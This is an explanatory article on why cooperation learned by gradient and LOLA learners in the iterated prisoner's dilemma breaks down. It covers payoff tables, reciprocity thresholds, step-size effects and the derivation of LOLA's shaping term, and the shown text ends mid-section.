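# Why learned cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma breaks down: LOLA and related learners

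## The game, the strategies and the ways learned cooperation can fail

The iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) is a game in which the same two players face a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier moves. Biologists and economists use it as a standard model of cooperation between self-interested parties. Machine learning researchers use it as a small test of whether two programs end up cooperating when each learns a strategy by improving its own payoff. Programs that learn in the most straightforward way usually end in mutual defection. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced a learning rule, LOLA, under which two learners mostly arrive at tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

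That result is fragile. With a different learning step size, a different way of storing the strategy or a different random start, LOLA learners may never start cooperating, or may start and then stop. Researchers have offered several explanations, which concern more than one kind of failure.

### One round, and many

In a single round each player chooses to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Foerster and colleagues used these payoffs, with the row player's first:

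| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

A player earns one point more by defecting than by cooperating, whether the other player cooperates (0 instead of −1) or defects (−2 instead of −3). Two players who reason this way both defect and get −2 each, although each would get −1 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing alone.

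LOLA's payoff table is a shifted version of the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Nowak and Hilbe, 2024) gives the payoffs as b − c for mutual cooperation, −c for cooperating alone, b for defecting alone and 0 for mutual defection. With b = 2 and c = 1, these are 1, −1, 2 and 0, and subtracting 2 from each gives LOLA's payoffs. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) starts from a version in which mutual cooperation is worth 1/3, so it multiplies the payoffs by 3 before subtracting 2.

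The subtraction doesn't change the incentives, because it lowers every total by the same amount whatever anyone does. The multiplication doesn't change them either, but it makes a plain learner's steps three times as long, so step sizes from papers with different payoff scales are not directly comparable. The incentives depend on the ratio c/b, which is 1/2 here.

Foerster and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.96 in the repeated game, so a payoff counts for 4% less with each round of delay. The expected totals are the same as in an undiscounted game that has a 4% chance of ending after each round, and so lasts 25 rounds on average. A player who gets −1 in every round has a discounted total of −1/(1 − 0.96) = −25. Papers often multiply such totals by 0.04 to get a per-round figure.

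By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided each player gets more than the minimum the other could hold them to. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome because each player expects defection to bring retaliation in later rounds. But always defecting is also an equilibrium, and Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) stress in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that equilibrium analysis alone cannot determine which of the many equilibria players will reach. The outcome two learners reach depends on their learning algorithms.

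### Strategies with one round of memory

A memory-one strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table below, the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the other player's, so "CD" means that the player cooperated and the other defected. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) lists the well-known strategies in this form.

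| Strategy | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The number q is the chance of forgiving a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov, repeats its last move after a payoff of 0 or −1 and switches after −2 or −3. Having only one round of memory restricts a player less than it may seem. Glynatsi and colleagues explain, following a result of Press and Dyson, that a player gains nothing by using any part of the history that the other player ignores.

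Cooperating every time is the best reply to tit-for-tat (TFT) at γ = 0.96. Each time a player cooperates against TFT, it gives up 1 immediately and receives 2 one round later, which is worth 2 × 0.96 = 1.92 after discounting. The net gain is 0.92, regardless of earlier moves. Permanent cooperation yields a discounted total of −25, compared with −48 for permanent defection (0 in the first round and −2 in every later round), −25.92 for defecting once and then cooperating, and about −36.7 for alternating, starting with defection. The same calculation favours cooperation whenever γ exceeds c/b, the condition that Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*.

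Against tit-for-tat (TFT), an always-cooperator and a second TFT player both earn exactly −25 as long as nobody defects, so the second player gains nothing by being ready to punish. Once somebody does defect, by accident or to experiment, being ready to punish lowers that player's payoff, because two TFT players trade defections back and forth, while a player who ignores the first defection soon returns to mutual cooperation. Accordingly, Geng and colleagues find that the reinforcement learners they analyse do not settle on TFT, because a TFT player's partner does better by switching to always-cooperate.

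Win-stay, lose-shift has a different problem at these payoffs. If one of two players using it defects once and then returns to the strategy, that player gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in the next round, when both defect, before both go back to cooperating. Discounting reduces the loss to 0.96, so the defection pays by 0.04. Geng and colleagues give the general condition for stability as γ > c/(b − c), which for this table means γ > 1. Without discounting, *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations* (2022) gives the requirement as b ≥ 2c, which these payoffs meet exactly, with b = 2c.

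If a strategy looks only at the other player's last move, how much it can forgive without making defection profitable depends on its degree of reciprocity r. This is the probability that it cooperates after the other player cooperates minus the probability that it cooperates after the other player defects. (Wolfe and Plotkin use "reciprocity" alone for the first of these probabilities.) Tit-for-tat has r = 1, and both unconditional strategies have r = 0. Cooperating with a player using such a strategy lowers one's own payoff by c and raises the chance of cooperation in return by r, which is worth γrb. Cooperating is therefore better than defecting only if r is above c/(γb), about 0.52 in LOLA's game. A generous tit-for-tat player can forgive up to roughly 48% of defections before defecting against it becomes profitable.

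Without discounting, Glynatsi and colleagues give the limit as 1 − c/b, or one half. Wolfe and Plotkin place GTFT exactly on that limit, where the other player earns the same payoff whatever it does. Win-stay, lose-shift has two values of r, +1 after the player's own cooperation and −1 after its own defection.

### Learning by small steps

A program stores a strategy as a policy, which is a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a rule, called the parameterisation, for turning them into probabilities. The simplest parameterisation uses a table of five parameters, one for each situation, and converts each parameter θ into a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−θ). A parameter of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a parameter of 2 gives 0.88. This matters for learning because a small change in the parameter moves the probability by a quarter of that change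 when the probability is near 0.5, but by only about a hundredth when it is near 0.99. A neural network can represent the same five probabilities with many different settings of its weights.

Write V for one player's expected discounted total, which depends on both players' parameters. The gradient of V is a list that shows, for each of the player's own parameters, how fast V would rise if that parameter grew and everything else stayed put. A gradient learner computes this list, multiplies it by the step size δ, adds the result to its parameters and starts again:

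new θ = old θ + δ × (gradient of V)

A naive learner does only this. It treats the other player as fixed, although that player is taking its own step at the same time.

For memory-one policies a researcher can calculate V exactly. Two such policies fix the probability of each of the four outcomes in the first round (collected in a vector s) and the probability of moving from any outcome to any other (a four-by-four matrix P). With the player's four payoffs in a vector R, the discounted total is

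V = sᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹R

where I is the identity matrix and the inverse adds up all future rounds, each with its discount. Foerster and colleagues derived the gradients from this kind of formula. It requires knowledge of both policies, and it is out of reach for larger games in which neural networks choose the moves.

The program can instead estimate the gradient from play. It plays a batch of games and makes moves more likely if better-than-usual returns followed them. These estimates are right on average but noisy. Foerster and colleagues used batches of 4,000 games and a δ of 0.005, against a δ of 0.5 in one of their comparisons with exact gradients. OpenAI's 2017 announcement, *Learning to model other minds*, lists the need for large batches among the method's drawbacks, since they take a lot of memory and computation.

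The noise also changes what varies between seeds. A seed is the random starting point and the random draws of one training run. With exact gradients, only the starting parameters are random, and they determine the rest of the run. With sampled gradients, each move in each game is also random, so two runs from the same starting policy can diverge. Researchers therefore repeat each experiment. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs in the IPD, and Zhao and colleagues trained 20 or 10, depending on the setting.

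### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Two learners that finish training at −2 per round may have defected all along, which is a failure to find cooperation, or they may have cooperated for a long stretch and then stopped, which is a collapse. The final score is the same, but the explanations have little in common, because the first must cover why the learners never reached cooperation and the second what pushed them away from it.

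The literature often uses "collapse" for both. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the word to low cooperation in an evaluation phase, averaged over 30 seeds. We can't tell from this measurement whether any run had cooperated earlier. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), "cooperation collapse" means that self-interested players do worse than they could.

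A researcher needs each seed's payoffs over the whole of training to tell the two apart. An average curve that falls from −1 to −1.5 could come from a complete collapse in half of the runs or a partial decline in all of them. The researcher also has to decide in advance how much cooperation, sustained for how long, counts as reaching cooperation. A brief spike on the way to defection probably should not count.

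Payoffs do not reveal erosion of reciprocity, in which both players still cooperate but have stopped punishing defection. Two always-cooperators earn −1 per round, exactly like two tit-for-tat players. If a player always answers cooperation with cooperation but also forgives 90% of defections, its r is 0.1, so a cooperative move towards it gives up 1 and brings back 0.19. A permanent defector would average about −0.2 per round against it instead of the −1 from mutual cooperation, but the pair's payoffs do not show this weakness until one player starts learning to defect.

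Detecting this means finding out what each player would do in situations that no longer occur. If a player is a table of five probabilities, one can read this from the table, but more complicated players have to be tested. Pal and colleagues tested five language models by presenting each of the five situations 50 times and counting the answers. When the models played each other in games of "at least ten rounds", every pair cooperated throughout, so an observer of those games would have seen five identical players. In the tests, however, GPT-4o never cooperated again after a defection by either player, while Llama 3.3 still cooperated about a quarter of the time after it had cooperated and the other player had defected.

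Zhao and colleagues used two tests. The first counted a pair as having found tit-for-tat if its average reward was above 80% of the best possible and each player cooperated with probability below 0.65 after the other defected. The 0.65 threshold is lenient. At c/b = 1/2, a player who forgives 60% of defections passes, even though an opponent would earn more by defecting against that player than by cooperating. Zhao and colleagues call the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and also report the average cooperation probabilities for each situation, which are more informative. The second test, for policies that remember the whole game, matched trained players against a scripted opponent that always defects. This catches unconditional cooperators, but it cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from a player who never forgives, because the scripted opponent never cooperates.

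Tracking r during training can also help to explain a collapse. If r drops below c/(γb) while payoffs are still near −1, and defection follows, erosion is the likely cause. If cooperation breaks down while both players are still punishing defections reliably, the cause must be something else, perhaps the learning rule itself or steps that are too large.

Exploitation, finally, can be seen only in the two players' separate payoffs. Their average payoff in this game is the share of cooperative moves minus 2, so it is −1.5 both when one player always defects against one who always cooperates and when two players choose each move by coin toss. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA learner with a naive learner, the LOLA learner got −1.28 per round and the naive learner −1.54. Given the game's payoffs, these figures mean that the LOLA learner cooperated in about 55% of rounds and the naive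 learner in about 63%, with later rounds counting for less. The exploitation was mild, since the naive learner did worse than its partner but still clearly better than the −1.99 it got against another naive learner.

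## Plain gradient learners: how reciprocity wears away and defection follows

Foerster and colleagues' naive learners ended close to permanent defection. Wolfe and Plotkin explain such outcomes with a version of the game simple enough to work out by hand. Their players use reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's last move. Each strategy is defined by p, the probability of cooperating after the other player has cooperated, and q, the probability of cooperating after the other player has defected. A player with a high q is forgiving, and the degree of reciprocity is r = p − q. Written as (p, q), tit-for-tat is (1, 0), always-defect is (0, 0) and always-cooperate is (1, 1).

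The game has no discounting, so a player's payoff is its average per round over a very long game. Wolfe and Plotkin also keep p and q between 0.001 and 0.999, so even the most consistent player makes the wrong move on average once in a thousand rounds. These rare errors considerably affect what the players learn.

### When cooperating more pays

Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of rounds in which players 1 and 2 cooperate. Player 2 cooperates with probability q₂ after a defection, and with a probability higher by r₂ after a cooperative move, so

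x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

Player 1 receives b whenever player 2 cooperates and pays c whenever it cooperates itself. Its payoff is therefore

π = bx₂ − cx₁ = bq₂ + (b·r₂ − c)x₁

Player 1 can't influence the first term and can only change x₁. Because the effect of x₁ depends on b·r₂ − c, a higher x₁ helps player 1 if player 2's degree of reciprocity, r₂, is above c/b and hurts if it is below. The ratio c/b is the familiar threshold without discounting, and it is one half when b = 1 and c = 0.5.

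Solving for x₁ gives the payoff in terms of the two strategies alone:

π = [b(q₁r₂ + q₂) − c(q₂r₁ + q₁)] / (1 − r₁r₂)

The two components of player 1's gradient are

∂π/∂p₁ = (b·r₂ − c)(q₁r₂ + q₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²

∂π/∂q₁ = (b·r₂ − c)(1 − q₂ − p₁r₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)²

These simplify to (b·r₂ − c)·x₂/(1 − r₁r₂) for p₁ and (b·r₂ − c)·(1 − x₂)/(1 − r₁r₂) for q₁. Both have the sign of b·r₂ − c, so player 1 learns to cooperate either more in both situations or less in both, and its own strategy doesn't affect which. Each probability changes faster the more often player 1 uses it, so learning mostly changes p₁ when player 2 nearly always cooperates and q₁ when player 2 nearly always defects. When both players reciprocate strongly, one cooperative move sets off a long series of others, so the denominator is very small and the gradients are very large.

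This explains most of what happens to learners that start at random. If p and q are equally likely to take any value, only one player in eight has r above one half, and only one pair in 64 has two such players. So in nearly every pair, at least one player starts by learning to cooperate less. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 1,000 separate pairs from random starts, with δ = 0.02 and a small random disturbance in every update. By step 1,240, 98.9% of the pairs had fallen below 5% cooperation, and the other 1.1% remained near full cooperation. That share is close to one in 64, although the pairs that kept cooperating need not be the ones that began with both players above the threshold. The rest are failures to find cooperation, since their players had never learned to cooperate.

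### Why reciprocators become forgiving

When two players already reciprocate, each has a partner with r near 1, so b·r₂ − c is positive and both p and q rise. But p is already near its maximum and can barely increase, so q rises more than p and r falls.

Forgiving is an improvement for the individual player because it cuts short the retaliation that follows an error. But it also weakens the other player's incentive to cooperate. A lower r₁ does not change player 1's payoff as long as player 2's strategy stays the same, and a naive learner assumes that it will. The effect appears only in player 2's gradient, which contains the factor b·r₁ − c. Once r₁ is below c/b, that factor is negative and player 2 learns to cooperate less.

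Suppose player A has reached (0.999, 0.6) and player B (0.999, 0.2). A's degree of reciprocity r is 0.399 and B's is 0.799. With b = 1, c = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, B's p falls by about 0.03 in the first step because A seldom punishes defection. A becomes slightly more forgiving, because B still reciprocates strongly enough for cooperation to raise A's payoff. Eleven steps later, B's r has also dropped below one half, and both gradients then point towards less cooperation.

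The speed of the drift towards forgiveness depends on how often players defect. If the partner never defects, a player never uses its q, and the gradient for q is zero. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, illustrate this with two pairs that start at full cooperation. Two exact tit-for-tat players stay there, while two always-cooperators learn mutual defection. Tit-for-tat wears away under this learning rule only when there are errors, and the drift slows as r approaches c/b because b·r₂ − c shrinks towards zero. Two identical players taking very small steps would stop at the threshold.

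### The same start with two step sizes

Real updates have a finite size, and a large one can carry both players past the resting point. The numbers in this example are calculated from Wolfe and Plotkin's formulas, not taken from their simulations. Let b = 1 and c = 0.5, with both players at (0.999, 0.001), which is tit-for-tat with rare errors. They cooperate in only half of all rounds, because each error starts a run of retaliation that lasts until another error ends it. The factor b·r₂ − c is 0.498 and the denominator 1 − r₁r₂ is about 0.004, so both components of the gradient are 0.498 × 0.5 / 0.004, or about 62.3.

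With δ = 0.2, one step would raise each probability by more than 12. The limits hold both at 0.999, and the two players are suddenly near always-cooperate. Their r is now zero, and they unlearn cooperation over the next twelve steps:

| Step | p | q | r | Share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 0.899 | 0.999 | −0.10 | 91% |
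| 4 | 0.669 | 0.962 | −0.29 | 74% |
| 6 | 0.404 | 0.849 | −0.45 | 59% |
| 8 | 0.134 | 0.624 | −0.49 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.313 | −0.31 | 24% |
| 13 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.1% |

The probability of cooperating after the other player cooperates, p, falls first because both players still cooperate most of the time, so p governs most of their moves. By step 6, each player cooperates after 40% of the other's cooperative moves and 85% of its defections, roughly the reverse of tit-for-tat. As defections become common, the probability of cooperating after a defection, q, falls too.

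When the same two players use δ = 0.0001 instead, the first step raises q only to about 0.007, but that is enough to bring cooperation to 88%. After roughly 16,000 steps, q is 0.1 and cooperation is at 99%, but q doesn't reach 0.4 until about step two million. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.4, r falls from 0.9 to 0.6, while the share of cooperative moves rises by less than one percentage point. After that, q continues to rise slowly towards 0.499, where r equals c/b.

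The first step determines which of the two outcomes occurs. It takes r below one half if δ is above about 0.008. After a smaller first step, the gradient is so much flatter that later steps don't overshoot either. The players can't undo an overshoot. Wolfe and Plotkin prove that if players share one strategy and one step size, and δb is at most (1 − c/b)² (0.25 here), r stays below c/b once it falls below it.

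Changing the step size alone can therefore turn lasting cooperation into collapse from this starting point. But step size does not explain learned defection in general, because nearly all the random pairs described above defected with a step size of 0.02 rather than 0.2. The example also starts in the only corner of the strategy space where gradients are this steep.

The parameterisation matters as much as δ, because a step size that destroys cooperation under one parameterisation may be harmless under another. Wolfe and Plotkin's players adjust their probabilities directly. If they instead stored a number and passed it through a sigmoid to get q, the same change in the stored number would move a probability of 0.001 only a thousandth as far, and the gradient for that number would also be a thousand times smaller. The first step with δ = 0.2 would then raise q from 0.001 to about 0.00101.

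### A population with fast and slow learners

In Wolfe and Plotkin's main experiment, 2,500 players learn together. At each step, every player plays all the others and a copy of itself, then averages its gradient over these games. All players then update their strategies simultaneously. Starting strategies are random, but the learning is deterministic. In one version, every player has a step size of δ = 0.2. In the other, each player has its own fixed δ, drawn from between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average. The population with equal step sizes ends in always-defect. The population with varied step sizes approaches generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), with p near 1 and q near one half, and earns almost as much as a population of unconditional cooperators.

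Forgiveness collapses early in both populations. The average random opponent has r = 0, so at the start every player's gradient favours less cooperation, even for a player near tit-for-tat. Fast learners soon come close to always-defect, while slow learners have barely moved and some still have a high p. Against opponents who nearly always defect, learning lowers q 999 times as fast as p. These slow learners therefore lose their forgiveness but remain willing to return cooperation, which makes them tit-for-tat players even though nothing rewarded tit-for-tat. When all step sizes are equal, every player goes through the early phase in which both p and q fall.

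Both populations then enter what Wolfe and Plotkin call the transient unforgiving state, in which every player's q is at its minimum of 0.001 and players differ only in p. The population with equal step sizes enters this state with the higher average p, but its most reciprocal members are less reciprocal than those in the population with varied step sizes. To test whether this difference decides the outcome, Wolfe and Plotkin swapped the step sizes at this point. The population that had arrived with varied step sizes still reached GTFT after they gave all its members the same, sufficiently small step size. The population that had arrived with equal step sizes still defected after they gave its members varied ones.

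The formulas show why a few strong reciprocators can outweigh a higher average. On this line, an opponent with degree of reciprocity s contributes to a player's gradient in proportion to

(bs − c)(s + 1) / (1 − (p − 0.001)s)²

where p is the learning player's own. For a player at always-defect, meeting one opponent with s = 0.9 cancels out meeting about 1.5 always-defectors. For a player with p = 0.999 it cancels out about 147, because two strong reciprocators have a lot of cooperation to gain from each other. So reciprocators can be learning to cooperate more at a time when everyone else is still learning to defect.

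In the third stage, the reciprocators reach the ceiling for p and begin to forgive. As they become more cooperative, the remaining defectors start to score higher by cooperating with them than by defecting. From about step 4,500 the population leaves the unforgiving line, and by step 5,800 every player has p = 0.999, with an average q of 0.41.

The last stage is slow and slightly uneven. When the average q nears one half, some of the most forgiving players find that they can defect without much punishment, and their p drops. The others respond by forgiving less, and p rises again for nearly all of the defectors. At step 25,000, one player out of 2,500 was still below the ceiling, with p = 0.68. To see where this was heading, Wolfe and Plotkin took a weighted sample of 125 players, multiplied their step sizes by 100 and ran ten billion more updates. The sample came very close to GTFT but did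 not reach it.

### What Wolfe and Plotkin prove, and recovery from a disturbance

Wolfe and Plotkin prove a sufficient condition for each outcome, which applies once every q is at its minimum. Both conditions use the sum of all opponents' contributions, which are positive for opponents above c/b and negative for those below. If the sum is positive for a player at always-defect, it is positive for everyone, and the whole population moves to tit-for-tat. If the sum is negative even with every strong reciprocator at the greatest weight it could have for any player, the whole population moves to always-defect. Each movement makes its own condition easier to satisfy at the next step, so it can't reverse. Both results hold even if players have different step sizes.

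The theorem about defection holds for the full process. The equal-step population meets the theorem's condition by step 1,900, and from there always-defect is certain. The result about tit-for-tat is less useful because it requires q to stay at its minimum, and q rises when players start to forgive, which they do once everybody reciprocates. The varied population left the unforgiving line before it met the condition, so its route to GTFT is a simulation result with a plausible explanation but no proof.

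A third theorem shows that when every player has p at its ceiling, the gradients leave every q unchanged only if all players are at GTFT, with r exactly c/b. A player facing such opponents earns the same whatever it does, so its gradient neither moves it away from GTFT nor brings it back if something pushes it away. Raising every player's q by one millionth is enough to send a population of 250 with equal step sizes to always-defect. With varied step sizes, the same increase makes the population move away for a long time and then return, because the slow learners again keep a high p while the fast ones fall.

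Wolfe and Plotkin repeated this, this time moving a random share of the players in random directions by up to 0.01. No player returned to the ceiling for p in 500 trials with equal step sizes, but every player did in 500 trials with varied step sizes. Cooperation therefore lasts in the varied population because the population recovers from small shocks, not because players near GTFT resist being moved.

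It is doubtful that much of this carries over to a pair. The smallest populations in which Wolfe and Plotkin tried varied step sizes had ten members, and under the same settings some reached cooperation and others did not. With 1,000 members, the ratio b/c and how much the step sizes varied almost completely determined the outcome. Varied step sizes work by preserving some of the strong reciprocators present at the start, and a pair may easily start without any.

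### Learning from a different partner each time

The population that McAvoy and colleagues studied also reaches cooperation, although all its members have the same step size. They compared two ways of organising 1,000 gradient learners with memory-one strategies. In the first, 500 fixed pairs learned only from each other. In the second, each player met a new random partner at every learning step, played about 10,000 rounds and then took one step of size δ = 0.001. In each round, a player scored 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone.

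Over 100 runs, the fixed pairs ended with an average payoff slightly above 1, because a few of them learned to cooperate. With random partners, the average first fell and then rose to 3. This took around 100,000 learning steps when the starting probabilities clustered near 0 and 1, and about ten times as many when they were spread evenly. Groups only slightly larger than two did not reliably reach 3.

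In both Wolfe and Plotkin's study and that of McAvoy and colleagues, selfish learning first destroys most of the cooperation in a random population, then rebuilds it around the remaining reciprocators. McAvoy and colleagues traced this with reactive strategies. After 400 steps, most players were near always-defect and a small remainder was near tit-for-tat. By step 3,000, that remainder was drawing defectors towards cooperation. By step 10,000, most players returned cooperation and forgave some defections, but not so many that exploiting them was worthwhile.

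The papers differ on why reciprocators survive. Wolfe and Plotkin think they survive in McAvoy and colleagues' study because the encounters are short. Their own test is consistent with that: when they added small random disturbances to every update, a population with equal step sizes also settled near generous tit-for-tat (GTFT). Meeting one random partner at a time adds similar noise, because a player's gradient then depends on which partner it meets.

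Noise can't be the whole explanation, though. McAvoy and colleagues also derived an equation for an infinitely large population, in which chance meetings average out, leaving only the mean gradient. This equation also led to near-full cooperation. The two studies also use different payoffs, starting distributions and step sizes (0.001 and 0.2), so one can't tell from the comparison alone which difference is responsible. The worked example with two tit-for-tat players gives some reason to suspect step size.

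Random partners help in some games but not others. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma where taking turns at defecting pays more than mutual cooperation, large groups learned to take turns, while fixed pairs mostly defected. But in the "battle of the sexes", where two players want to coordinate but disagree about how, fixed pairs did nearly as well as possible and random partners did not. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, the population needs some variety. McAvoy and colleagues point out that changing partners won't help if everyone starts at always-defect.

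### Cycles among players who imitate

Evolutionary game theorists had described the loss of reciprocity long before, in populations whose members copy successful strategies instead of following gradients. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 simulations, as Wolfe and Plotkin summarise them, populations of random reactive strategies usually ended up at always-defect. Occasionally tit-for-tat became established and was then replaced by generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), which resisted defectors. When Imhof and Nowak added mutation in 2010, cooperation no longer lasted, and populations kept moving between cooperative and defecting phases.

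The cycle is clearest with only three strategies. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found that finite populations go from always-defect to tit-for-tat, then to always-cooperate, and back to always-defect.

The erosion of reciprocity among gradient learners corresponds to the shift from tit-for-tat to always-cooperate in evolving populations. While everybody cooperates, unconditional cooperators earn as much as tit-for-tat players and can become common by chance. Defectors can then exploit them. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018) calls such two-stage takeovers indirect invasions and cites simulations in which they make up more than 80% of the transitions in populations above 500. Gradient learners become similarly vulnerable in a different way. Exact tit-for-tat players have no gradient that would make them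 drift. Errors create a gradient that points steadily towards forgiveness and, if the steps are small, vanishes at r = c/b.

Adaptive dynamics is a closer relative of gradient learning. *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics* (2023) describes it as a process in which mutants differ only infinitesimally from the resident strategy and the population follows the gradient of a rare mutant's success. Two identical learners taking tiny steps move in the same direction as such a population, because each is in effect a slightly changed copy facing the original. Imhof and Nowak instead drew their mutants from the whole space of strategies, so a population of defectors can produce a tit-for-tat player in a single mutation, without passing through the intermediate strategies that do worse.

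That jump lets imitating populations leave always-defect repeatedly, but gradient learners have no equivalent. Against a partner who always defects, r₂ is zero and the factor b·r₂ − c equals −c, so every small move towards cooperation lowers a player's payoff, whatever its current strategy.

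## LOLA: learning that accounts for the opponent's next learning step

A player could benefit from becoming more willing to return cooperation if its partner is also learning, because a partner who can expect cooperation in return has a reason to start cooperating. The player gains nothing from this against a partner who always defects and never changes. LOLA's learning rule accounts for a player's effect on its partner's learning. In OpenAI's example, a LOLA learner called Alice works out how her policy affects the next update of another learner, Bob, and how that update will affect her reward. She then changes her policy so that Bob's learning helps her.

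Nothing in LOLA's learning rule refers to cooperation or the other player's welfare. The retrospective *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that researchers were surprised when LOLA learners rediscovered tit-for-tat.

### Deriving the update

Write V₁(θ₁, θ₂) and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) for the two players' expected discounted totals. In this notation, a naive player 1 makes the update

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁

A LOLA learner instead tries to increase the total it will have after player 2 has taken a learning step Δθ₂:

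V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

If the step is small, this is close to the current total plus the change that the step causes:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Player 1 doesn't know the step in advance. It assumes that player 2 is a naive learner, who moves along its own gradient:

Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂

The look-ahead rate η need not equal player 2's real step size, as *COLA* (2022), a later paper on LOLA's assumptions, points out. Substituting the assumed step gives the quantity that player 1 tries to increase:

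V₁ + η (∂V₂/∂θ₂)ᵀ ∂V₁/∂θ₂

Both factors of the product depend on θ₁. Differentiating with respect to θ₁ therefore adds two terms to the plain gradient:

- plain gradient: ∂V₁/∂θ₁
- anticipation term: η (∂²V₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ∂V₂/∂θ₂
- shaping term: η (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The matrices of second derivatives have one row for each of player 1's parameters and one column for each of player 2's. In the shaping term, each entry measures how much player 2's gradient changes when player 1 changes one of its parameters. The anticipation term adapts player 1's strategy to where player 2 is heading but ignores player 1's influence on that direction.

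Foerster and colleagues dropped the anticipation term because they were interested in influencing the direction. Their update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂) ∂V₁/∂θ₂

and player 2 makes the mirror-image update at the same time.

Later experiments support the view that the shaping term is the one that matters. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) tested LookAhead, a rule that keeps the anticipation term but leaves out the shaping term. LookAhead learners mostly defected in the IPD, while LOLA learners with all three terms mostly played tit-for-tat in 300 runs. Predicting the other player's next step is evidently not enough for cooperation, and including the anticipation term, which Foerster and colleagues had dropped from LOLA, does not obviously harm cooperation.

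LOLA's update rule is inaccurate when two LOLA learners play each other, because each assumes that the other is naive. Letcher and colleagues also prove that the shaping term can push players away from a pair of strategies at which both players' plain gradients are zero.

Values of η are hard to compare between papers. The shaping term multiplies two gradients, so doubling all payoffs doubles the plain gradient but quadruples the shaping term. Discounted totals at γ = 0.96 are 25 times as large as per-round averages, so with the same η, using totals makes the shaping term roughly 25 times as large relative to the plain gradient.

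### Why the shaping term rewards reciprocity

The effect of the shaping term is easy to see in the reactive strategies of Wolfe and Plotkin. Player 2's gradient contains the factor b·r₁ − c, so a higher r₁ shifts player 2's next step towards cooperation. Player 1 always gains from that shift, because it receives b from each extra cooperative move by player 2 and loses at most c by cooperating in return. The shaping term therefore pushes r₁ up even below the threshold c/b, where a higher r₁ only makes player 2 unlearn cooperation more slowly.

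Suppose both players start by choosing every move by coin toss, so that p = q = 0.5. With LOLA's payoffs (b = 2, c = 1), no discounting and players who adjust their probabilities directly, Wolfe and Plotkin's payoff formula gives these values for each player:

| | Plain gradient | Shaping term | Anticipation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (after cooperation) | −0.5 | +2η | +0.5η |
| q (after defection) | −0.5 | −2η | −0.5η |

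The plain gradient lowers both probabilities equally, so a naive learner cooperates less and less while r stays at 0. The shaping term makes r grow for any η. If η is above 0.25, p also rises, and the player moves towards tit-for-tat from the first step. At this starting point, the anticipation term points the same way with a quarter of the strength, so dropping it changes little.

The contrast is even clearer at always-defect, where the plain gradient is 0 for p and −1 for q, while the shaping term is +4η for p and −2η for q. A LOLA learner therefore becomes more likely to return cooperation, which a naive learner has no incentive to do. This doesn't lower the LOLA learner's own payoff as long as its partner never cooperates, and it reduces the payoff the partner would lose by starting to cooperate. Once both players have r above c/b, their plain gradients also favour cooperation.

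The sigmoid makes this escape much harder. The shaping term multiplies two derivatives with respect to player 2's parameters, so it scales with the square of the slope of player 2's sigmoid. At a probability of 0.5 the slope is 1/4, and the η needed to raise p increases sixteenfold, from 0.25 to 4. If player 2 cooperates after only 1% of defections, the slope is about 0.01, and the shaping term at always-defect is about 10,000 times weaker than without the sigmoid. A pair that slides towards defection before the shaping term takes effect may therefore stay there and fail to find cooperation.

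### What is left of the shaping term once both players cooperate

The same squared slope also matters when both players cooperate nearly all the time. The plain gradient then raises q, as it does for naive reciprocators, but the shaping term lowers q, which maintains the partner's incentive to cooperate.

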